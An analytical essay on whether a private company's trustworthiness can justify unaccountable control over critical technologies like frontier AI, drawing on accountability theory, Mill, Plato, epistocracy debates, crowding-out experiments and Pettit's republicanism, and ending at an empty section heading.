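# Whether the trustworthiness of private actors can justify unaccountable control over critical technologies

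## What is being claimed, and what makes control unaccountable?

Many people depend on technologies that private actors control. A private actor is a person, company or foundation that holds no public office. Its control is discretionary when it can decide how to build, release, use or withhold a technology without anyone else's agreement. Defenders of such control sometimes argue that the actor's honesty, skill or institutional background makes outside supervision unnecessary. Critics answer that an actor's good qualities do not settle whether anyone should hold that power unsupervised. Scholars of public administration debated a version of this question in the 1930s, and the rise of a few companies that build the most capable AI systems has made it more important.

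In November 2025 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people at a few companies were making the decisions about AI. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked him about himself and the head of the rival company OpenAI, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." The broadcaster's written story, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, includes the remark about discomfort but omits the question about elections. The clip circulated again a year later, and a columnist at the conservative site Townhall, quoting posts from the end of November 2026, assumed the interview was a few weeks old.

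Amodei was conceding a point, and he called for regulation in the same answer. He has never offered his own good character as a reason to leave him alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he warned that AI companies could "brainwash" their users and wrote that the governance of those companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny". In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give the technology up to the government. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said he would, to "the right combination of governments", but then backed away from "handing over" and suggested some kind of oversight or joint governance instead. He said a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

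The Townhall columnist comes closer to defending the arrangement, arguing that no one elected Amodei or Altman and no one should have, because voters cannot foresee where a technology will lead and an economy runs on competence, which a vote does not supply. But the column also says that the two men answer to the market and to a government that regulates the effects of their products, so it defends unelected control rather than unaccountable control. Cooper's question was about how someone comes to hold power, while accountability is about who can make that person answer for using it. Surgeons, for example, are not elected, but one who harms a patient may still have to face a medical board and a court.

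### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that trustworthiness makes outside checks unnecessary has a simple form:

1. The actor is trustworthy.
2. A trustworthy actor will use the power well.
3. Power in the hands of someone who will use it well needs no outside check.
4. So the actor may hold the power unchecked.

The first premise is a factual claim about a particular person or firm, and most of the people who have to assess it are outsiders. It therefore depends on whether outsiders can know who is trustworthy, and whether that person or firm will stay trustworthy.

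Trustworthy actors won't necessarily use a technology well, because well-meaning people misjudge things and work under pressure. Amodei has said that Anthropic faces "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from the company in February 2026, wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Both remarks, reported by Rogelberg, are testimony that the pressure exists, but they don't establish that anyone gave way to it. Judging what trusted actors do under pressure requires evidence of what happened when earlier critical systems were in trusted private hands, how AI companies have used their discretion over dangerous models, and whether the companies' internal checks hold them to their intentions.

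The third premise is moral. Someone could accept that a firm will behave impeccably and still object that everyone else lives at its mercy, a condition that political philosophers call domination. The premise therefore depends on whether unchecked power is wrong even when a trustworthy actor holds it. It also has a practical side, which favours the firm because an outside check gives power to whoever does the checking. If that is a government less trustworthy than the company, the check may do harm. This worry is sharpest over whether a company should be able to refuse to let an elected government use its technology.

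Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A stranger who would manage someone's savings well does not thereby gain the right to manage them. The size of the gap depends on what "may hold" means, and people who make the argument mean at least three things by it. The weakest is that the actor may keep the power until a better arrangement is available. A stronger one is that the actor is entitled to the power, so that taking it away would wrong the actor. This needs a premise about rights or legitimacy (the right to exercise power over others, as distinct from exercising it well), and the list contains no such premise. The strongest is that other people ought to accept the actor's decisions even where they disagree and could resist. Expertise gives people a reason to listen to advice, but a duty to obey requires much more justification.

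People also give different reasons for trusting an actor. Some point to character, some to competence, and some to institutional background, meaning where an organisation came from and what its founders set it up to do. The Townhall column is an argument from competence. Anthropic's admirers can also argue from background, since Amodei left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and, as CBS News recounts, started the new company in 2021 with six colleagues who left with him. Each kind of reason has a weakness. An organisation can lose the individuals whose character people trusted. Skill in training an AI model is no evidence of skill in deciding who should have it. Outsiders can learn from an organisation's background why people founded it, but they learn less about what it has become since.

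### Trust and trustworthiness

A highly trusted firm may not deserve that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude people take towards someone, from trustworthiness, a property of the person or body they are relying on. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, says, "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge." Customer numbers, favourable polls and a high valuation are evidence that people trust a firm, but the argument above requires the firm to be trustworthy.

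For O'Neill, judging trustworthiness means judging honesty, competence and reliability "in specific matters" (quoted in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study of her research). The argument's opening premise, however, describes the actor as trustworthy without saying in what matters. A company might deserve full confidence in its tests for dangerous capabilities but much less in its choice of which countries to sell to.

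Philosophers disagree about what must motivate a trustworthy person. On Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, the motive is a kind of self-interest: I can trust you when you want our relationship to continue and therefore count my interests among your own. This account suits companies because it doesn't require affection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He wants the relationship to continue and behaves reliably, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Hardin's account also has difficulty with firms that have no competitors. It relies on the trusted party having something to lose if the other leaves, and people who need a technology cannot leave its only supplier.

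It is also unclear whether a company can be trustworthy at all, since most philosophical accounts of trustworthiness start from relations between two people. Clark (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that people's dealings with business mainly involve reliance. The trustworthiness they need from a business is therefore responsiveness to the obligation that arises when someone offers others her own reliability as a reason. If Clark is right, a firm takes on a duty when it advertises its own safety.

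To trust someone is to accept that they have some discretion, and past a certain point, the more one monitors people, the less one is trusting them. This helps the case for leaving the actor alone, and it is perhaps why a demand for oversight can sound like an accusation. But although monitoring displaces trust, it doesn't make the actor less trustworthy, just as an honest bookkeeper is no less honest during an audit. O'Neill describes the accountability systems of recent decades as attempts to make trustworthiness easier to judge. On that view, an actor who refuses all checks also withholds some of the evidence for premise 1.

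### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" is often used vaguely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Mark Bovens tried to define it more precisely as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but Bovens thinks sanctions must be possible. Otherwise there is only what he calls the "non-committal provision of information". He denies that transparency is enough, since an actor can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

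Suppose a firm makes a diagnostic system that reads brain scans and detects strokes while doctors can still treat them. Sixty hospitals want it, but the firm can install it in only twenty this year, and the firm alone chooses which. Its doctors conscientiously rank the applicants by need, and the firm publishes the ranking with reasons. A rejected hospital can complain, but the firm can ignore the complaint. Under the definition, this control is both private and unaccountable, because even with the reasons published, no one can make the firm defend its ranking or change it.

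If a health regulator could demand the firm's records, hear the rejected hospital's complaint, and fine the firm or order it to decide again, the firm's control would be accountable. It would still be private, because the firm would own the system and make decisions without asking permission first.

Or suppose the health ministry buys the system outright and leaves the choice to a senior official, under a law that keeps the criteria secret, bars complaints to the courts and exempts the official from reporting to parliament. This control is public but unaccountable. The rejected hospital is no better off than it was with the firm, and may be worse off, since a ministry might also forbid it to buy a rival product. Voters could remove the government at the next election, but they are unlikely to do so over a decision they cannot see.

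The case also shows why the market, which the Townhall column appeals to, fits the definition poorly. Hospitals that have the system can impose a sort of consequence by canceling their contracts. But no forum has asked the firm to explain anything, and the rejected hospital has no contract to cancel.

Bovens is too permissive for this dispute in one respect. He accepts informal or even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, and he counts having to give an account in front of television cameras as an informal consequence. By that standard, the *60 Minutes* interview provided a small degree of accountability, because Amodei answered a journalist's questions with his reputation at stake. But he could have declined to appear, just as the stroke firm could invite an auditor this year and cancel next year's visit. The dispute is over whether the actor should be free of checks it does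 not choose, so the useful test is stricter and requires an external check, meaning a constraint that the actor cannot remove by its own decision. Control is unaccountable when its holder answers to no outside body able to question it, judge it and impose consequences.

Consultation fails this test as well. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide its model Claude. Obsolete objects that whether and how to use such input remains "entirely up to the companies". More generally, Bovens distinguishes participation from accountability because participation provides input before a decision and lacks the element of judgement and consequences. Such consultation may well improve the principles, but it leaves the company's discretion unchanged.

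Some of the confusion comes from a second meaning of "accountability". In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company can have the virtue without the mechanism, and the argument from trustworthiness in effect offers the first as a replacement for the second. Bovens recalls a related dispute between Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich over what makes a civil servant responsible. Finer held that the highest virtue was obedience to the government of the day, while Friedrich wanted "responsiveness to commonly felt needs and wants". Friedrich's official has to work out for himself what those needs are, as does the head of an AI company, but the official has a minister above him.

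### What makes a technology critical

Much private discretion is harmless. A games studio can cancel a popular title without giving a reason, and nobody expects it to answer to a tribunal. The argument matters for critical technologies, which meet three conditions together. People depend on the technology, meaning they have arranged their lives or work around it and would suffer from losing it. They can't switch to a substitute in time. And a bad decision about it can do irreversible harm. In the stroke case, a hospital with enough specialists to read its own scans loses little when the firm turns it down, but patients die if the hospital has no specialists and no other supplier.

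Public complaints about AI tend to start instead from how many people it affects. Steven Boykey Sidley, writing in the South African Daily Maverick after the Delhi AI summit of February 2026, argues that the public has a legitimate claim on how a system is governed if it shapes billions of lives. He quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris, who says that about six people are deciding the future for eight billion "without their consent". A decision matters more when it affects more people, but the number of users is a poor guide to how critical a technology is, since a billion people may use an app they would hardly miss and a few dozen hospitals may be unable to do without one machine.

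Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, meet the conditions unevenly. Around 300,000 businesses were using Claude in late 2025, according to CBS News, so dependence is already wide. But substitutes exist as long as several companies sell comparable models, so the case for calling any one company's model critical is weaker than the case for calling them critical as a group. On irreversible harm, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that the capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that could help make vaccines. Wrongly releasing or wrongly withholding such a model could therefore lead to deaths.

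Accountability also works less well when harm is irreversible, because, as Bovens describes it, the forum judges the actor only after the actor has acted. A fine does nothing for a patient who has already had an untreated stroke, though the prospect of a fine may make the firm more careful next time. Bovens does count a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. When the damage would be permanent, a rejected hospital would want its regulator to have this power more than any other.

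## What are the best arguments for leaving a trusted private actor unchecked?

Few people explicitly defend unchecked private control. The best arguments for it mostly come from writing on other questions, such as who should rule a city or how strict a constitution should be, and need some adapting to apply to a company. The AI industry has added its own argument that someone worse would otherwise hold the power.

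### The people who know best should decide

Johnson's *The Parable of the Ship* reprints part of Book VI of the *Republic*, in which Plato has Socrates describe a ship with a big, strong captain who is a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation and they insist that it can't be taught. They drug the captain, take over the ship and help themselves to the stores. They consider the true pilot, who watches the seasons, the stars and the winds, a useless "star-gazer". The pilot stands for the philosopher in a city that ignores him. Socrates concludes that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, as a sick man goes to a doctor.

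An AI developer fits the pilot's role fairly well. Its staff have watched their models fail in testing and can make an informed guess about the next model, while most legislators have only used the finished product. But knowing how to reach a port doesn't help a pilot choose which port to sail to. The stroke firm's doctors can estimate how many patients each hospital would save, but their medical training gives them no special claim to decide whether a remote region should come first even though fewer people live there.

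The philosopher Jason Brennan makes an argument from competence that doesn't require philosopher-kings. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines three juries: one ignored the trial, one believed a conspiracy theory, and one convicted the defendant for being a Muslim. He thinks a defendant has no duty to submit to any of them. From this he derives a "competence principle", that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, when those deciding are incompetent or decide incompetently. Brennan would apply the principle to voters too, because they hold this kind of power over one another.

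In a Los Angeles Times article (2016), Jason Brennan argues that voters know so little because a single vote almost never changes a result. He compares learning economics to vote well with studying for a one-in-100-million chance of winning $10 million. His alternative is "epistocracy", in which the votes of more knowledgeable citizens count for more. A country might give extra votes to people who pass a test, or pick 10,000 citizens at random, give them some training, and let only them vote.

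The argument can be adapted to AI. Suppose a company understands what a frontier model can do and the legislature does not. If the legislature can overrule the company, everyone is exposed to an incompetent decision about something that could kill people. On this view, the legislature has to justify its interference because it is the incompetent body. The argument does not need to claim that the company has a right to rule anyone.

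The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know best are entitled to rule. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The inference needs another premise, perhaps that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. But then people could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism was true, and if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide. Estlund thinks the same objection applies to rule by economists.

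In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) also answers Plato's doctor analogy, arguing that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent and that medical knowledge alone would not be enough. Plato's own example fits this, since the sick man goes to the doctor himself.

Estlund grants that some people know better than others. But he holds that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise would be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, leaving out the crazy and the vicious. He doubts that any ranking of political experts above everyone else would pass this test, partly because highly educated people may share a trait that distorts their moral judgement and that nobody has thought to look for. A reasonable person could have the same worry about the staff of an AI company.

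Caplan was unconvinced, and wrote in his reply on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out every plausible arrangement, including democracy. That is a serious objection to the test, but it doesn't help a company much, because a company would fail the test too. Estlund defends democracy by comparing it with a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because everyone can see that the procedure tends to reach the truth. People outside a company usually cannot see how it reached its decision.

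Brennan's answer to Estlund gives only limited support to someone defending an unchecked company. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post by Caplan, quotes him agreeing that knowledge does not justify power. A nutritionist, for example, may not force a diet on anyone. Brennan claims only that incompetence is a reason to withhold power. That might justify removing an ignorant regulator, but replacing it with a competent one would solve the problem just as well. In the Los Angeles Times, Brennan also calls for judicial review and constitutional limits on epistocrats because "concentrating power among the few invites abuse". The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing in Reason, doubts that anyone has the knowledge to make epistocracy work well.

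The company can point out that Estlund and Brennan are both writing about governments, which enforce their decisions with police. A company that refuses to sell something has not ordered anyone to do anything. This seems right about the games studio that cancels a title, but it is less convincing about the stroke firm, because a hospital with no other supplier has to live with the firm's decision much as it would with a ministry's.

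Amodei himself has rejected the argument from competence, at least for governing. On 25 November 2026, *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. In a post the same day, which NDTV Profit printed in full, Amodei denied holding this view. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, which he doubted, he thought people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He was arguing against government by AI, but the same reasoning would apply to government by an AI company, and he added that he had come out strongly against AI labs "usurping power".

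It is harder to say how far the post commits him. It lists AI companies among those who will make "some of these decisions" but leaves open who decides which ones. Mills also quotes him saying in February that people will want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by the story. The two statements can be consistent, since a hospital, for example, may let software read its scans and still keep the power to switch it off.

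### A good enough person needs no supervision

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill sets out fairly, and then attacks, the long-standing claim that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. On this view, a virtuous and intelligent ruler with absolute power would pass good laws, reform bad ones and appoint the best people. A company founder with full control has similar advantages. She can delay a profitable launch without persuading shareholders, or fund safety research that a committee would have cut.

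Even assuming the despot stays good, Mill calls the idea that rule by a good despot would be the best form of government a "radical and most pernicious misconception". The more obvious objection, that power corrupts, only casts doubt on whether the despot would stay good.

Mill begins by pointing out that a good despot would also have to be all-seeing. The despot would need accurate information about every part of the administration, in every district, and enough hours in the day to supervise it all. Good character provides neither the information nor the time. Even an honest head of an AI company depends on what her staff tell her about the models and on what customers happen to report.

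Mill then grants even that, which leaves one man of superhuman energy managing the affairs of a "mentally passive people". People who have no say in their common affairs stop informing themselves and eventually stop caring. Mill therefore thinks that a good despotism could do more harm in an advanced country than a bad one, which at least gives people something to resist. If an AI company settled every hard question about its models wisely for ten years, legislators would have little reason to learn the subject, and they would be badly prepared if the company then came under worse management.

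Mill also thought that people's interests are safe from neglect only when they can stand up for those interests themselves, because even well-meaning rulers overlook things that are obvious to the people affected. The stroke firm's doctors may rank a hospital low because its records show few strokes, when its patients live so far away that many die before anyone records their strokes. If the hospital has a right to contest the ranking, the firm will learn this.

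A defender might suggest a despot who allows a free press and listens to complaints. Mill asks what happens when public opinion turns against him. If he gives way, he becomes something like a constitutional king. Otherwise he must suppress the opposition or govern against permanent hostility. A company that consults the public faces the same choice when the public gives an answer the company dislikes.

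Mill allows an exception for a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided the dictator uses the power to remove whatever stands in the way of the people's freedom. This resembles the weakest version of the argument from trustworthiness, in which an actor may keep its power until a better arrangement is available. Mill's condition would also require the actor to work toward that arrangement. A company could therefore claim the exception if it lobbied for a regulator with power over it, but not if it lobbied against any such regulator.

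Mill's chapter, *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government*, concludes that everyone should ultimately have a share in sovereign power. But Mill was writing about a country's whole government, and a company controls one technology. Citizens with plenty of other public business won't become passive because a firm decides when to release a model. Mill's worry about passivity does grow, however, as more decisions come to depend on such models.

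Even Plato was wary of relying on character. In Paul Shorey's translation for *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, Socrates says that few people have the makings of a true philosopher, and that the best natures turn out worse than ordinary ones when they grow up in bad conditions. He thinks that courage and the other qualities that would fit someone to rule also help to corrupt him, as do wealth and powerful relatives, and that great crimes come from vigorous natures that have gone wrong.

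### Checking people can make them worse

David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to suppose that every man is a knave. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) give the two usual reasons for following his advice. The first is that people do behave like knaves when nothing constrains them. The second, which holds even if most people are decent, is that harm grows disproportionately as conduct gets worse, so designers should plan for the worst case.

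The economist Bruno Frey argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that laws built on distrust can destroy the goodwill that makes people behave well without being forced to. Economists call this effect "crowding out". Someone who did the right thing for its own sake now does it to avoid a penalty, and may stop where there is no penalty.

The best argument for leaving an AI company alone may be that oversight could weaken its employees' own concern for safety. Nobody can write down in advance everything safe training requires, so a lot depends on employees who raise a worrying test result when no rule obliges them to. If the company spends its effort on satisfying inspectors, those employees may learn to ask only whether they have complied.

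There is evidence for crowding out. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when six day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. In a survey of laboratory and field studies, Frey concludes that crowding out can sometimes outweigh the ordinary effect of an incentive. He also finds the reverse, "crowding in", where an outside intervention strengthens people's own motivation.

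In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld used an experiment to measure the effect. They paired students anonymously, one as "agent" and one as "principal". The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent could give the principal any number of points, and the principal received double that amount, so a purely selfish agent would give nothing. Beforehand, the principal chose whether to leave the agent free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Agents stated what they would give with and without the minimum.

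| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 halved the average gift, whereas a minimum of 20 made hardly any difference. Many principals seem to have expected this, since only about a quarter of them imposed the minimum of 5, but nearly half imposed the minimum of 20. Agents who gave less under control tended to say they took it as a sign of distrust.

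The result has not replicated very well. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the two weaker conditions four times with 476 students. They again found hidden costs of control, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits.

Even if the original numbers are right, they are only weak evidence about large firms. The agent in the game can punish a distrustful principal by giving less, and nobody else suffers. An AI company that skimped on safety because a law had offended it would harm bystanders and probably itself. The students also had no shareholders or sales targets, so they may have had more goodwill to lose than a company already under commercial pressure.

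It also matters who imposes the limit. In another version of the game, the experimenters set the minimum of 10 themselves, and agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. A law that applies to every developer looks more like the experimenters' minimum than like a principal's, which an agent can take as a personal insult.

The averages also don't show that every minimum, even the lowest, stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing. When one bad decision can do irreversible harm, it may be worth accepting slightly worse behaviour from good actors to rule out the worst behaviour from bad ones. This is the worst-case reasoning that Frey criticises, and it is most convincing for critical technologies.

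Other experiments suggest that the effect of a check depends on its strength, but not in a simple way. Bohnet and Frey, with Steffen Huck, found that people kept contracts when the chance of enforcement was high or low, but broke them when it was middling. When enforcement is unlikely, people deal only with partners they have reason to trust, so honest people do better, whereas with middling enforcement they deal with almost anyone, and cheats do well. Falk and Kosfeld, by contrast, found that the weakest control did the most damage. The two results may not conflict, since one concerns the reliability of the courts and the other a personal act of distrust, but both give a government reason to doubt half-hearted regulation.

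Frey himself does not recommend doing without checks. He says a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation but still convey basic trust in citizens and politicians. *In defense of knavish constitutions* argues that politics turns people into knaves whatever the constitution, and that constraints cultivate virtue better than a lack of constraints does. Something similar could be true of commercial competition. So the evidence on crowding out is useful mainly for designing checks. A regulator that explains its rules and applies them to every company will probably lose less goodwill than one that singles one out for suspicion.

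### Somebody worse would have the power

Anthropic builds AI even though it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less.

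This is a reason for building the technology. It becomes a reason against checks only with the further claim that a check may slow the careful company while its rivals carry on, which could increase the overall risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of a disaster is 5% if the careful company stays ahead and 15% if a careless one overtakes it. A new rule cuts the careful company's risk to 3%, but slows it enough to give the careless company a one-in-four chance of taking the lead. The overall risk then rises from 5% to 6% (three quarters of 3% plus one quarter of 15%), even though the careful company itself has become safer.

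This argument requires only that the company be better than whoever would take its place, whereas the argument from character requires it to be especially good. Mills reports a similar remark by Amodei that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if an adversary fielded them first.

But every company can sincerely say this about the others. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Later that year they and several colleagues founded OpenAI as a non-profit. By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could raise more money, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to control it, at least at first.

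On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can). Sutskever and Brockman said they shared this fear, and so they objected to Musk's terms, which would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they thought it was a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also had doubts about Altman and asked why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others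 committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left the board early the next year.

Sutskever and Brockman pointed out that the founders could choose a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, so they didn't have to choose between Musk and Hassabis. Their argument didn't depend on Musk being a bad man, or worse than Hassabis.

Later history also raises a problem for the argument. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new company could claim to be more trustworthy than its rivals, but each also added a competitor to the race that supposedly made it necessary.

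Even when the comparison is sound, it rarely justifies exempting a company from all checks. In the invented example, the rule did harm because it slowed only the careful company. If it slowed both companies equally, the careful one would keep its lead and the risk would fall from 5% to 3%. The argument still mostly holds when the rival is foreign, because one country's regulator cannot bind another country's companies. But a company that makes this argument has an interest in its being accepted, so someone else still needs to confirm that the rival is worse and that the rule would let the rival get ahead.

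### The checks already exist

A more practical argument is that private companies are already under a good deal of control, because customers can leave, investors can sell, and people who suffer harm can sue. The Townhall column that defends AI chiefs being unelected also says that competition is the private sector's own protection against tyranny. It calls the free market "a different form of democracy", in which even Musk or Jeff Bezos finds out whether people want what they are making. On this view, adding a public body with a veto would sacrifice efficiency for a protection people mostly have already.

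In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies should develop AGI and that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in them. The companies would operate under the laws of their host country, with strong standards of corporate governance. In his comparison, this would give foreigners a bigger stake than a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, and it would be easier to set up than an international laboratory like CERN because company law and stock markets already exist. A country whose citizens own part of the leading company also has less reason to race against it.

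Bostrom and the columnist both claim that something already checks companies, or that fairly familiar institutions could, so neither is defending unchecked control. This makes their claim easier to test, because we can examine whether each supposed check can hold a company to account.

The market does poorly on this test, as the stroke case showed, and it also has trouble meeting the columnist's own standard. The Townhall column says democracy is good because it lets people consent to the power that governs them "and to remove it when it fails". Customers can take their money elsewhere, but the same people remain in charge as long as enough other customers stay, and people who were never customers have no spending to withdraw.

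Investors provide some check on a private actor. Shareholders can usually question managers and vote out directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, although founders sometimes keep enough votes to prevent this. Some AI companies also have unusual boards and trusts. But shareholders act in their own interest, and a decision that endangers other people may raise the share price.

The law is a real external check because a company cannot repeal it, but its strength depends on what it covers. A court can award damages for a harm the law recognises to someone who can prove what caused it, usually after the harm has happened. If no law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, a judge cannot make up for the missing test afterwards.

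Bostrom's proposal relies on all of this and adds a wider group of owners. He presents it as better than the realistic alternatives, not as ideal, and it might well be better than a secret government project. But votes in a company normally go with shares, so a large investment fund would have millions of votes while someone with no savings would have none, however much she depended on the technology.

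## Is unchecked power wrong even in good hands?

The arguments for leaving a trusted actor alone mostly treat a check as a way to prevent bad decisions. On that view, someone who will use power well needs no outside check, which is premise 3. Mill attacked this idea by describing what a good despotism does to the people living under it. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks those people are unfree even before the despot does anything to them. He defends republicanism, a theory whose name comes from ancient Rome and which is unrelated to the American party.

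### The master who never interferes

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts with a single choice, such as whether a doctor speaks out about a product her hospital uses. Other people interfere with the choice if they remove one of her options, attach a penalty to it or mislead her about it. Thomas Hobbes held that she is unfree only if something stops her from doing what she wants to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. He concluded that she is free only if every option is open to her, including those she doesn't want to take.

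Pettit accepts this but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if every door is open, the doctor can go where she wants only while he is willing. If open doors were all that mattered, she could make herself freer by flattering him. Pettit thinks flattery can no more free her than contentment can free a prisoner. His critic Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes an earlier paper in which Pettit denies that people can free themselves by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Pettit concludes that freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper, a condition he calls non-domination.

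The traditional example is a slave whose kindly master lets him work, travel and speak as he likes. If freedom were merely the absence of interference, we would have to say that this slave has a good deal of it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Pettit argues that he doesn't, because he acts by permission. He can do what he wants only because the master is willing to let him, and he can do nothing about it if the master changes his mind. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) grant that a slave may be better off with a kind master than with a cruel one, but deny that the kindness makes him free.

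The example bears directly on premise 3 because the kindly master is by definition someone who uses his power well, so more evidence of his goodness wouldn't weaken the objection to his power. The theory doesn't imply that he has done anything wrong, and Pettit notes that he may even wish he didn't have the power. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that such power is "arbitrary" only in the sense of being unchecked, so its holder may have an excellent reason for every decision. In one of his examples, a team of lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. This would be true however skilled the lifeguards were and however much they cared about the swimmers.

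Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's terms at OpenAI because of what those terms would have enabled him to do, whatever he intended.

Pettit is concerned with power over people's basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and the choice of a job, rather than with every power one person has over another. He thinks people have enough protection in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the "eyeball test". The test depends on whether people have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a defiant person with plenty to fear still fails. The customers of a games studio pass easily, but a doctor whose hospital depends on the only supplier of stroke software may not, if the supplier could punish the hospital for what she says.

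### What it takes to control power

Some interference is compatible with freedom. In Simpson's example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only after a day's notice. If he asks for the key tonight and she refuses, she is interfering on his terms. If she kept it after the day was up, even out of concern for his health, she would be dominating him.

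Pettit insists that the control must come from outside the powerful party. In a passage that Simpson quotes, he says that even if he thought it wrong to interfere with someone, he might still do it out of weakness or malice, so only "external checks" can contain his domination. By this standard, neither a founder's conscience nor a policy that the company can rewrite controls a company's power. A company could, however, voluntarily create an external check by irrevocably giving an outside body the power to overrule it.

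Republicans disagree about who has to exercise the control. Lovett and Pettit report that some require the person subject to the power to exercise control herself, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by people who make common cause with her, or by well-designed laws. Pettit proposes three kinds of control over governments. The constitution limits in advance what officials may do, citizens can contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and citizens elect the main officials and set the terms for appointing the rest. For protection against private bodies, he relies on criminal law, the right to sue, special protections for workers and consumers, and laws that let them form unions or bring class actions.

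None of this gives each person a veto, and a hospital may still fail to get the stroke software under a fair system. A government passes Pettit's "tough-luck test" if people who lose from a decision can put it down to bad luck and don't have to suspect a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. The test applies well to the hospital too. If it loses after a regulator has heard its case, it has some reason to think it was unlucky, whereas if the firm never had to listen, it has only the firm's assurance of that.

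Pettit allows that law isn't always necessary, because social norms or the prospect of losing other people's esteem can be "manifestly enough" to hold the powerful back. A company might find some comfort in this, since companies care about their reputations. But concern for its reputation would have to restrain the company even when it wanted to misbehave, and the people depending on it would have to be able to see that it did. That is easier to believe of a restaurant than of the sole supplier of a technology that few outsiders understand.

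### From masters to companies

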